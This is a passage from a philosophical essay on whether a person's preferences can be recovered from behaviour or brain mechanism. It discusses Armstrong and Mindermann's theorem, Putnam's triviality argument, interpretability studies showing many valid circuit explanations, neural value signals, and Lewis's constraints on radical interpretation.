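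The reader then proposed scoring each pair on how well p(R) predicts behaviour, how highly R rates what people actually do, and how simple p and R are. This would exclude −R for someone who mostly acts sensibly. But another commenter had already pointed out a problem with assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Human activity may, for reasons nobody yet understands, be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. If so, an AI that relied on this assumption might infer that people want that future.

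### Whether Occam's razor really fails

The theorem about simplicity limits how complex the degenerate pairs can be, but it doesn't prove that they are simpler than the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are, but admit that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative.

One of their arguments is that the intended pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, the pair has to specify how strongly irrelevant digits affect the price each person offers for each product, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and haven't found one.

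Critics on LessWrong answered that these arguments show only that the intended pair is complex. Karl's policy is complex too, because a brain with billions of neurons produces it. The arguments would need to show that the intended pair is more complex than the simplest program that generates π. That program may work by pursuing Karl's goals with Karl's biases, in which case the intended pair is the simplest one. The shortest program for each degenerate pair would then contain p and R, plus extra code to convert them into the degenerate pair. If that code took 30 bits, Occam's razor would favour the intended pair over each degenerate one by 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one. Two pairs can therefore have similar complexity, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and still have very different probabilities.

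The NeurIPS reviewer had a related doubt about an earlier draft, which assumed that information about a person's biases remains complex even for someone who already knows π. The reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper didn't justify, but later found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* explains that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's policy. The intended pair specifies both what Karl does and how far each action falls short of what would have been best for him. If no short program can compute the shortfalls from π, then a program for the intended pair must be substantially longer than a program for π. The degenerate pairs don't need this extra length because they treat either none of Karl's actions or all of them as mistakes.

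Which side is right depends on what makes a pair the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann mean the pair that fits human judgements about what is rational, and those judgements vary. They cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the intended pair depends on who is judging Karl, it contains information about the judge. We shouldn't expect to find that information in the simplest program for Karl's behaviour, which is a good reason to accept the conjecture.

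But the critics could mean the pair that describes how Karl's brain actually works, if there is one. The conjecture is much less certain on this reading, because the shortest description of π could well be a description of the mechanism that produces it. The arguments about culture and changes of mind would then be irrelevant.

Even so, Occam's razor is a poor guide to the sign of the reward function. It takes no more code to choose the lowest number in a list than the highest, and engineers often write programs that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. If the shortest program for π contains a number that Karl's brain makes as small as possible, we naturally call it a cost and conclude that Karl wants it to be low. This is surely right in most cases, but it relies on the assumption that people tend to get what they want, which we can't infer from the program's length. That assumption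 is normative, even though one bit is enough to choose between R and −R.

### The comparison with physics

The critics also argued that the theorem proves too much. Physicists explain events using laws L and initial conditions C, so that L applied to C gives the whole history of the universe, E. One degenerate pair has an empty void as its initial conditions and a single law that E happens next. Another has all of E in its initial conditions and a law that adds nothing. We can construct both from the correct pair with a little extra code. The critics saw no reason why such pairs should stop Occam's razor from working on people if they don't stop it from working in physics.

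*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that people who build an AI to serve someone's preferences can't leave a choice between equivalent theories unsettled, as physicists can. A theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts would fit every possible observation as well as Einstein's does, and an engineer could use either to calculate a satellite's orbit. Two sets of preferences can also make identical predictions about a person, but an AI that maximises one may act very differently from an AI that maximises the other.

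A critic can correctly object that physicists also want to know what would have happened if someone had dropped the glass, which the law that E happens doesn't tell them. But Karl's policy π already includes what he would do in situations that never arise, so its counterpart in physics is a complete account of what would happen from every possible starting point. Physicists with such an account would have nothing left to predict. Having π would likewise leave us nothing to predict about Karl's behaviour, but we still wouldn't know how to help him.

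The comparison looks more promising if we can study many minds. Part of the evidence for Newton's law of gravitation was that one short formula covered apples, moons and comets. Suppose explorers learn the complete policies of several alien species and find that a single planner, combined with a different reward function for each species, accounts for all of them. They would have good evidence that the planner describes something real about how minds work. It would also be more plausible that the shortest program for all these policies contains the planner and the reward functions.

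However, the greedy planner is also a single planner that covers every species, as long as each species gets a reward for following its own policy. A short loop can convert the explorers' theory into this degenerate one, and the loop doesn't get appreciably longer as they visit more planets. So the degenerate theory never becomes much more complex than the explorers' theory. Most false theories in physics do become much more complex than their rivals, because their defenders have to add an exception for each new observation the theory gets wrong, whereas the degenerate theory fits every observation.

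The explorers would have trouble interpreting even a real regularity. Suppose every species prefers one fruit today to two tomorrow. Even if this pattern were as reliable as a law of physics, the explorers would still have to decide whether the impatience is a planning mistake or whether the aliens care more about today. If they sent each species an AI to manage its orchards, that decision would determine whether the AI lets the aliens eat the fruit now.

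### Whether the theorem concerns only behaviour

Defenders of well-defined values can reply more directly that the theorem is only about what someone could infer from π. Other physical facts about Karl might still settle his goals, since Block's lookup table could share his policy without wanting anything. Similarly, facts about a speaker's brain might favour one of Quine's translation manuals.

This is correct, and it limits what the theorem proves. The concept of preference may rule out some of the compatible pairs, so there may be fewer admissible interpretations than compatible pairs. For example, if Karl's planner outputs π whatever the reward function is, his wants play no part in producing his behaviour. If a preference has to help cause behaviour, a pair with this planner doesn't describe his preferences.

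Evidence about what Karl would do with a different reward function could help us rule out planners, because a planner specifies what a person would do under every reward function and Karl's behaviour reveals only what he does under the one he has. If we could identify the part of his brain that stores his reward function, we could work out what he would do if that part were different, and reject any planner that gave the wrong answer. But this assumes that we already know which part of his brain stores his goals and which part carries out the planning.

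Armstrong partly anticipated the complaint by imagining an observer who has studied a person thoroughly, including the wiring of the brain, and therefore knows the person's policy, π. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the observer uses the wiring only to work out π, and the theorem then relies on π alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede in an appendix that this extra information might help. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds two kings. The cards on the table are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, so she has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the money she has already staked, but she calls, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands.

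Alice may have called because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large sum, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, since every dollar Alice gains is a dollar Bob loses. Her call is consistent with both because each is paired with a different belief about who will win.

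Alice's algorithm could show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One takes her cards and the cards on the table, estimates her chance of winning, and calls if the chance is above 50 per cent. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below 50 per cent. Anyone who read the programs would say that Alice wants money in the first and wants Bob to win in the second.

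The programs are easy to interpret because Armstrong and Mindermann gave their variables helpful names. A reader knows that a number represents Alice's chance of winning because the variable is named "P_win". If it were named "P_lose", the same code would suggest the opposite goal. Brains have no labels, so someone who had traced every connection in Alice's brain would still need to know what the activity of each group of neurons represents. One commenter asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. A bridging rule for preferences would have to do what that function does.

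Another commenter on Armstrong's post raised a more basic doubt. If nature didn't build people out of a planner and a reward function, then no way of dividing their behaviour into the two is true, although some may be more useful than others. If an engineer designed a robot with one module that stores its goals and another that makes its plans, there would be a good case for calling one division of its behaviour correct. But a human brain may have many interacting parts that each do a little of both. If so, we could understand every part of Karl's brain and still disagree about which parts an AI should serve and which it should correct.

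## Rival interpretations of a fully known mechanism

People can disagree in this way even about a machine far simpler than a brain. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine called H in a world with three buttons, B(0), B(1) and X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn, and switches between B(0) and B(1) each time an outsider presses X. After N turns it shuts off. That is H's whole algorithm, so we know everything about how H chooses.

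Armstrong gives three reward functions that fit H. R(0) gives a point for every press of B(0), and R(1) gives one for every press of B(1). R(2) gives a point for pressing B(0) when X has been pressed an even number of times, and for pressing B(1) when that number is odd. Suppose H runs for 10 turns and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth turn.

| Reward function | What pressing X does to H | H's score | When a helper should press X |
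|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | coerces it, like forced brain surgery | 4 | never |
| R(1) | frees it, as if from tiresome social obligations | 6 | once, before the first turn |
| R(2) | changes what it enjoys | 10 | it makes no difference |

We supplied the descriptions in the second column. The algorithm contains only a switch and two movements, and someone who wanted to help H would have to choose a description before deciding whether to touch X.

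One reader asked in the comments why the answer wasn't simply that H has no values, just as a pen has none even though it marks paper until someone presses a button and the tip retracts. The reader is probably right about H. The reader suggested that a reward function really applies to a system if the system predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action that scores best, as a chess computer does. Armstrong planned to use this condition too, but replied that many human values, especially those people haven't examined much, behave like H and its buttons.

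A chess program's goal can be ambiguous even when its code is known. Another reader had imagined chess programs that prefer to keep their bishops, and Armstrong asked whether such a program is trying to keep them or trying to win, with a programming error that inflates a bishop's value. Players usually count a bishop as worth three pawns and a rook as worth five. If the program's code counts a bishop as six, it may keep a bishop rather than exchange it for a rook, even when the exchange would win the game. Anyone can read the number the program maximises, but that number could be its goal or a bad estimate of its chance of winning, and a programmer would need to know which in order to improve the program.

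### Which algorithm a physical object runs

So far we have assumed that we know which algorithms H and the chess program run. Someone who starts from a purely physical description must first work out which algorithm the system runs, and Putnam argued in 1988 that the answer too depends on the interpreter. He claimed that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

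A three-state automaton cycles from "want tea" to "fetch tea" to "drink tea" and back to "want tea". A stone warms steadily in the sun, and we can match its temperatures to the automaton's states.

| Temperature of the stone | 10 °C | 11 °C | 12 °C | 13 °C | 14 °C | 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mapping | want | fetch | drink | want | fetch | drink |
| Another mapping | want | drink | fetch | want | drink | fetch |

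On the first mapping, the stone is in the state "want tea" whenever it is at 10 or 13 degrees. Each physical state leads to the next, so the stone goes through the automaton's states in the right order. On the second mapping, it implements a different automaton, which drinks the tea before fetching it. This works for any object that never returns to exactly the same physical state during the period, which is true of almost anything in changing surroundings. If having a preference were just a matter of running the right program, as Putnam's earlier theory suggested, the stone would have every preference.

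The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a mapping must also hold in circumstances that did not occur. If a cloud had cooled the stone from 12 degrees back to 11, the stone would have gone from "drink" to "fetch" under the first mapping, which breaks the automaton's rule.

But Chalmers found that this condition isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock that never repeats a reading and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. We can map "dial at 1, clock at 5" to the state the automaton would reach five steps after starting in state 1, and map every other combination the same way. This mapping is correct for every starting state, and we can build one like it for any automaton that takes no inputs.

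Chalmers therefore also required the automaton's state to consist of several components, perhaps one for thirst and one for the position of the cup. A separate part of the object must embody each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this reply compelling, but then ask which mappings between parts and components we should allow.

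The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a test based on how much of the computation the mapping itself does. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess, and they translate each chess position into a state of the water, wait, and translate the resulting state back into a move. If their translation program could find the move just as quickly without the waterfall, the waterfall contributes nothing. The stone fails this test because we had to run the automaton ourselves to fill in the table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that relabelling the states of a wall after the fact doesn't make the wall produce independent outputs in response to different inputs.

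These two replies deal with the stone, but they don't remove all ambiguity. Consider an electronic gate whose output voltage is high when both its inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes AND, since its output is true only when both inputs are true. If low voltage means "true", it computes OR, since its output is true whenever at least one input is. Both interpretations are correct for every possible input, treat each wire as a separate part, and require only a trivial translation. Engineers choose between them by looking at what the gate is for.

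Relabelling the voltages is much like reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function, which leaves behaviour unchanged. H presents a further difficulty because the three accounts of it agree on its algorithm, its parts and what it would do in every circumstance, so Chalmers's conditions and Aaronson's test can't tell them apart. Even if we solved Putnam's problem completely and knew which algorithm a brain runs, we would still have to work out what its owner wants.

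### Neural networks with every weight visible

Artificial neural networks let researchers test how much they can learn from complete access to a mechanism. Researchers can read every weight, run the network on any input, and change the activity of any neuron to see what happens. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, they use this evidence to try to work out the network's algorithm.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own standards single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list and check the candidate explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Another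 checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

To explain the network, Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

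They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. To test a candidate set of neurons, they ran the network on one input but gave those neurons the activity they have on another. The candidate passed if the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms in this example, and both had candidates that passed, with 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons.

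The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

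These counts exaggerate the problem for anyone interested in preferences. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a person's preference for tea doesn't depend on where in the brain it is stored. Two binary inputs also allow only four combinations, so there is little evidence to separate rival algorithms. But the counts also leave out some rivals, because the researchers deliberately ignored relabellings that swap 0 and 1, like the one that turns AND into OR.

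Later studies found similar ambiguity in language models but disagree about how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters carry out the same function. Ambiguity of that kind would be fairly harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits that researchers might find through different, equally defensible analyses, and concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable.

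*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also reports that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when it has high confidence. If brains are similar, examining them would help most with preferences that behaviour already makes clear, such as Nadia's wish to keep her hand, and least with her doubts about the four-day week.

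### Any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a result closer to Putnam's. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a function that converts a layer's activity into new variables without losing any information. They then look for the steps of an algorithm among these variables. The theorem states that if alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map matches the two perfectly.

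The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues argue that most of these assumptions are realistic, but note that some networks violate the ones about layers.

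Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument. The theorem covers the effects of interventions on the network and assigns different steps of the algorithm to different variables, so it is harder to dismiss than Putnam's stone example.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. A competent model should continue with "Juana". Using complicated alignment maps, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to untrained models with random weights. Those models can't pick the right name, so the maps must have supplied much of the computation, as in Aaronson's waterfall. With simple linear maps, the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task during training.

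The complicated maps also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names absent from the data used to fit them. This suggests that we could reject the most contrived interpretations by allowing only linear maps or by requiring maps to work on new examples. But some networks appear to store information in non-linear ways, so banning complicated maps could exclude the correct interpretation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

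Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all these algorithms. They add that not all of them will explain it well, because we usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in unfamiliar cases. Suppose a child can look at a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and say whether both pairs match or both differ. We might explain this by saying that she compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then checks whether the two results agree. If so, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows, provided she can tell up from down, whereas a contrived map gives us no reason to expect this.

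This reply works well for scientists who have seen only some of a system's behaviour. It helps less with H, because all three reward functions correctly predict what H will do in every new case. Geiger and colleagues also say that the right restrictions on maps may depend on what we want to explain. Two teams that want to help Karl could therefore try to explain different things and accept different accounts of his brain, unless something about helping him determines what they should explain.

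Allowing only linear maps doesn't remove every false interpretation either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron, added to a language model, that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still combine it with the part of the model that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Copying this combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes the verb from "is" to "are". The experiment wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural.

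They found a similar illusion in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. They located a feature that seemed to record whether to carry a one, and changing it altered the tens digit as expected. But when they removed the two dimensions of activity that contained the feature, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent. The feature could control the answer, but the model barely needed it. (Models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

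Neuroscientists could make the same mistake. If stimulating some neurons makes Karl choose tea, his preference for tea may still be located elsewhere in his brain. But the earlier example is also encouraging for those who think values are well-defined, because a further experiment showed that the interpretation was false. Some of the ambiguity that remains after a first look inside a system is only underdetermination, which more evidence can remove.

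### A value signal in the brain

The defender would benefit most from the discovery of a quantity in Karl's brain that puts tea, holidays and careers on one scale and drives his choices. It would closely resemble a utility function, and we wouldn't need to infer it from his behaviour.

There is some evidence for a signal of this kind. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, we can say that a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. The firing rates of some neurons tracked the value of the chosen drink on this scale, whichever juice it was. In 2013, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined the results of 206 brain-imaging studies of people.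 They found two regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, where activity tends to rise with the value a person places on a reward, whether it is money or something else, such as food.

In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed the usual interpretation of such findings, proposing that the brain doesn't normally choose by representing value on a common scale. It could instead learn directly what to do in each situation, much as a driver learns to brake at a red light without comparing the worth of braking and accelerating. People also use rules of thumb that don't require values, such as buying the brand they recognise. Neurons whose activity rises with value in an experiment may be responding to something else that varies with value, such as how much attention an option attracts.

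Using these signals to find out what someone really wants is also circular. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad inferred the value of each juice from the monkeys' choices, then classed neurons as value neurons because their activity matched those values. If Karl chose coffee while his supposed value neurons indicated a higher value for tea, we could conclude that he had made a mistake or that we had misidentified the neurons. Evidence from many other choices could make one conclusion much more plausible, but we would still need a view of what makes a signal a value signal.

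Suppose, though, that Hayden and Niv are wrong and that a single signal drives all Karl's choices. Raising it for tea makes him choose tea, and blocking it leaves him unable to choose. This would rule out the theory that he would act the same way whatever his rewards were. It would also let us identify some mistakes without relying on his behaviour, for example when the signal is higher for tea but his hand slips and he takes the coffee.

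Finding such a signal in Karl's brain wouldn't tell us whether he wants what it favours. A smoker desperate to quit may have a strong signal for cigarettes, and we could describe it as part of what the smoker values or as part of the addiction. There may also be more than one candidate signal. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss a theory that distinguishes how much an animal likes something from how much the animal wants it. Sugar may taste good to an animal at any time, but hunger makes the animal want it more. If the two signals favoured different things for Karl, finding both in a scan wouldn't tell us which one to serve.

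Juechems and Summerfield mainly ask where reward comes from. A game-playing machine gets its points from a programmer, but an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, so its brain must work out how rewarding each one is. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

The proposed solution is that the brain represents its current state, θ, and a desired state, θ*, called the setpoint. Reward is a reduction in the distance between them. Suppose Karl is one unit short of food and three units short of water. His distance from the setpoint is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. A unit of water reduces it to √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it to 3, a reward of 0.16. He therefore prefers water, although he may prefer food once he has drunk enough.

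They suggest that people also learn setpoints for things such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. This theory would describe Karl's wants in more detail than a single value signal does, but it leads back to the problem of H. Suppose Karl is content with his salary until advertisements raise his setpoint for wealth, and he starts working every weekend to close the gap. The advertisements may have manipulated him, freed him from undue modesty or simply changed his tastes. A scan could reveal the old and new setpoints without showing which of these happened. An AI could close the gap by making Karl richer or by lowering his setpoint again, and either would reduce the distance between θ and θ* to zero.

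### Values in the way people divide up possibilities

A person's values might also include more than a reward signal. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer cares about the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans a meal she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" Aronowitz calls the way someone divides up options and outcomes a state space, and argues that Masha's state space still contains some of her old values.

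The division can change what she does even if her rewards stay the same. Suppose four dishes would give her the following rewards.

| | Meat | Dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy | 9 | 5 |
| Mild | 3 | 8 |

Suppose also that she first picks the category with the higher average reward, then the best dish in it. If she asks "meat or dairy?", dairy averages 6.5 to meat's 6, so she eats the mild dairy dish. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy averages 7 to mild's 5.5, so she eats the spicy meat. Someone who knew only her reward for each dish couldn't predict which dish she would eat.

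One objection is that Masha's values are all in the table and her old question is just a poor way of pursuing them. Aronowitz replies that this would be plausible if people derived their state spaces from their current rewards, as an engineer might design a maze-solving robot to notice only what helps it escape. But human state spaces have other sources, including culture and personal history. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a tendency in French to use a new verb at that point.

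This evidence supports the claim that state spaces have sources of their own, but not every source of a choice is a value. It would be strange to say that French speakers care more than German speakers about people turning corners. Masha's case is more persuasive because her question comes from a rule she once valued. But knowing where the question came from doesn't tell us whether she still values the rule or has only kept the habit. If she asks a friend to order for her, a complete scan of her brain could show the friend both the rewards in the table and the question she would have asked, but the friend would still have to decide whether to order the spicy meat or the mild dairy dish.

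## Constraints that might single out one interpretation

Masha's friend would probably order well. People often choose meals and presents for one another without brain scans, and they succeed far more often than they would if every interpretation that fits a person's behaviour were equally good. They succeed because they already know a lot about what people are generally like. The strongest argument for determinate values starts from this knowledge. Even if physics allows many interpretations of a person, the concept of a preference may rule out nearly all of them.

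### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis gave the all-knowing interpreter of Karl a "general theory of persons", a mass of common-sense platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. Lewis thought these platitudes implicitly define "belief" and "desire", so nothing counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to them. If he is right, an interpreter who relies on them adds nothing to the physical facts, just as someone who counts the bachelors in a room adds nothing by relying on the definition of "bachelor".

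Lewis summed up the theory in six principles, four of which mainly concern language. The principle of truthfulness requires us to interpret Karl as someone who tries to say only what is true and expects the same of others. Generativity requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules. Manifestation requires that his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. The triangle principle requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

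The rationalization principle, that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what his body does, matters more for preferences. Lewis stated it in terms of expected utility. Given those beliefs and desires, what Karl does at a given moment should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, of all the things he could do. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work. If getting wet would lower his utility by 10 units, carrying the umbrella lowers it by 2, and he thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, then leaving it at home has an expected utility of −5 and taking it has −2. These beliefs and desires explain what he does, but so does the theory that Karl is certain the day will be dry and enjoys carrying umbrellas.

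The principle of charity counts against the second theory. Under this principle, Karl should turn out to have the beliefs and desires he ought to have, by our standards. Lewis anticipated the objection that our standards are only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" A crude version of charity would give Karl our beliefs and desires wherever the other principles allow it. Lewis preferred a version that makes allowances for Karl's different life. There should be some common set of basic values that would lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. There should also be a common way of learning from evidence that would lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's beliefs given his evidence. The match is only rough because upbringing, which may have taught Karl to like raw eel,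 for example, also affects basic values.

The principles of charity and rationalization rule out the degenerate pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. If Iris hates coffee and always does the opposite of what she wants, she has no good reason to take the cup, and the same is true if she wants nothing. If her only goal is to do whatever her policy prescribes, she has a reason for everything she does, but nobody would find that goal intelligible in a person. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the two principles normative assumptions, and they would be right that nobody can derive them from Iris's behaviour. Lewis would answer that the principles are part of the concept of desire, so someone who says that Iris has spent her whole life pursuing what she hates is no longer talking about desires.

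This answer works well for a person's life as a whole but less well for particular habits. It would be absurd to suppose that Iris always acts against her wishes, but many people drink more coffee than they would like to.

Two interpreters with different ideas of what people ought to want could each apply charity faithfully and reach different conclusions about Karl. Charity also favours giving Karl values like ours wherever the evidence is thin, so an interpreter needs more evidence to conclude that a hermit sincerely prefers solitude than to conclude that a sociable person likes company.

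### Fit, humanity and other people

Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* argues that Lewis's 1974 paper has misled many readers, and reconstructs a better theory from Lewis's later papers and letters. This theory has two groups of constraints. Principles of fit concern the causes and effects of mental states. For instance, a state is an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up. Principles of humanity concern what people can intelligibly believe or want, and are mainly used to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

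Suppose we ascribe probabilities Pr and utilities U to Karl. The central principle of fit for beliefs and desires is roughly that if he received some evidence e, his probabilities should become Pr(·|e), the old ones updated on e, and he should then do whatever has the highest expected utility under Pr(·|e) and U. This must hold for every piece of evidence he could receive, including evidence he never gets. In Elliott's example, Karl may be afraid of clowns without ever meeting one, provided that the sight of a red nose and silly shoes would make him run.

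The same principle separates the two theories about the umbrella. Suppose a good forecast would lower Karl's probability of rain to 10 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home would then have an expected utility of −1, compared with −2 for taking it, so a Karl who dislikes getting wet would leave it behind, while one who enjoys carrying umbrellas would still take it.

Elliott also shows why an interpreter should keep track of evidence as well as choices. Karl is cycling along a path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To learn how he ranks the last two, we might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But if Karl found that he couldn't, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. His choice would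 then be the reverse of his actual preference, because finding that he couldn't change lanes also gave him evidence about what the other cyclist could do.

Some rival interpretations still fit Karl's behaviour equally well. An interpreter can often raise a probability and shrink the matching utility without changing anything Karl would do. Suppose Karl avoids flying. On one interpretation, he thinks the chance of a crash is one in a million and gives a crash a utility of −1,000,000. On another, he thinks the chance is one in 100,000 and gives a crash a utility of −100,000. The product is −1 either way. As long as a crash remains unlikely, evidence about safety changes both products by about the same factor, so it doesn't help the interpreter choose between them.

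The difference matters to anyone who knows more than Karl does. Suppose a travel agent knows that the real chance of a crash is one in ten million, and that the time lost by taking the train would reduce Karl's utility by 0.05 units. Flying carries an expected loss of 0.1 on the first interpretation and 0.01 on the second. An agent acting for Karl should therefore book the train if the first is right and the flight if the second is.

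Principles of humanity are supposed to settle such cases. Lewis thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. They also rule out contrived desires, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. But they do little to settle the case of Karl and the aeroplane. On one interpretation he is unusually afraid of dying, and on the other he overestimates the danger, and both kinds of people exist.

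Facts about other people provide a further constraint. In postscripts to the 1974 paper, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) compares Karl with a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of a certain model, one hardware state means that register 17 holds a particular number. The state means the same thing in a defective calculator of that model, even if it has unusual effects there. Likewise, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that normally plays the role of that desire in human beings, even if another interpretation would suit him better considered alone.

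This gives the interpreter far more evidence. *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, a blog post on these later papers, doubts that much indeterminacy remains once we consider all actual and possible people who share Karl's state. But Lewis noticed that bringing in other people can also create indeterminacy, because it may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to. If he smokes, the state that makes him reach for a cigarette may play one role in smokers and another in human beings generally.

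### Whether the credo is an argument

Lewis admitted that he might have overlooked some constraints. Still, at the end of the paper he declared his faith that any proof that the known constraints allowed two perfect interpretations of Karl, with different beliefs or desires, would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

Lewis's claim can't serve as an argument that values are determinate. On this claim, any counterexample would only show that the list of constraints is incomplete, so no counterexample could count against it. Lewis himself called it a credo, and Elliott notes that he offered no proof.

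A commitment of this sort can still be reasonable. When energy seemed to go missing in one kind of radioactive decay, Wolfgang Pauli kept the law of conservation of energy and proposed in 1930 that an unknown particle was carrying the energy away. Experimenters detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Lewis reasoned similarly in 1983, when he argued that principles of fit leave the contents of people's minds badly underdetermined and concluded that further constraints must be at work.

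The neutrino was a good proposal partly because experiments could have failed to find it. Lewis's credo allows a roughly similar test. He required the constraints to come from common sense, since importing a scientific discovery would change the subject. According to Elliott, he also held that ordinary people should be able to recognise a constraint, once it was explained, as something they had believed all along. So if two interpretations of Karl both seem perfect, we can look for a principle that separates them and see whether people recognise it. People would recognise the rule against craving mud. It is much harder to think of a recognisable principle that would settle whether Karl fears death too much or misjudges the danger of flying. If nobody can find one, accepting the credo means believing that common sense contains one anyway.

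Elliott reports that Lewis often stressed how little common-sense psychology settles in unusual cases, because people have no reason to prepare for puzzles that will hardly ever arise. It would be surprising if such a loose theory always left exactly one perfect interpretation.

The credo also covers only people whom some interpretation fits perfectly. That may be more people than it seems. On Elliott's reading, the platitudes describe agents who are near enough to rational, so a forgetful or biased Karl can satisfy them completely. But more interpretations will meet this looser standard, because an interpreter who is allowed to treat some of Karl's actions as ordinary mistakes has to choose which ones.

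### When every interpretation is a compromise

Lewis readily conceded another kind of indeterminacy. Sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the constraints, and different ways of balancing them lead to different compromises. One of his examples is a compulsive thief's confused desires. Suppose the thief throws away everything he steals and regrets every theft. A desire for the goods would explain why he takes them but not why he throws them away, while a desire to stop stealing would explain the regret but not the thefts.

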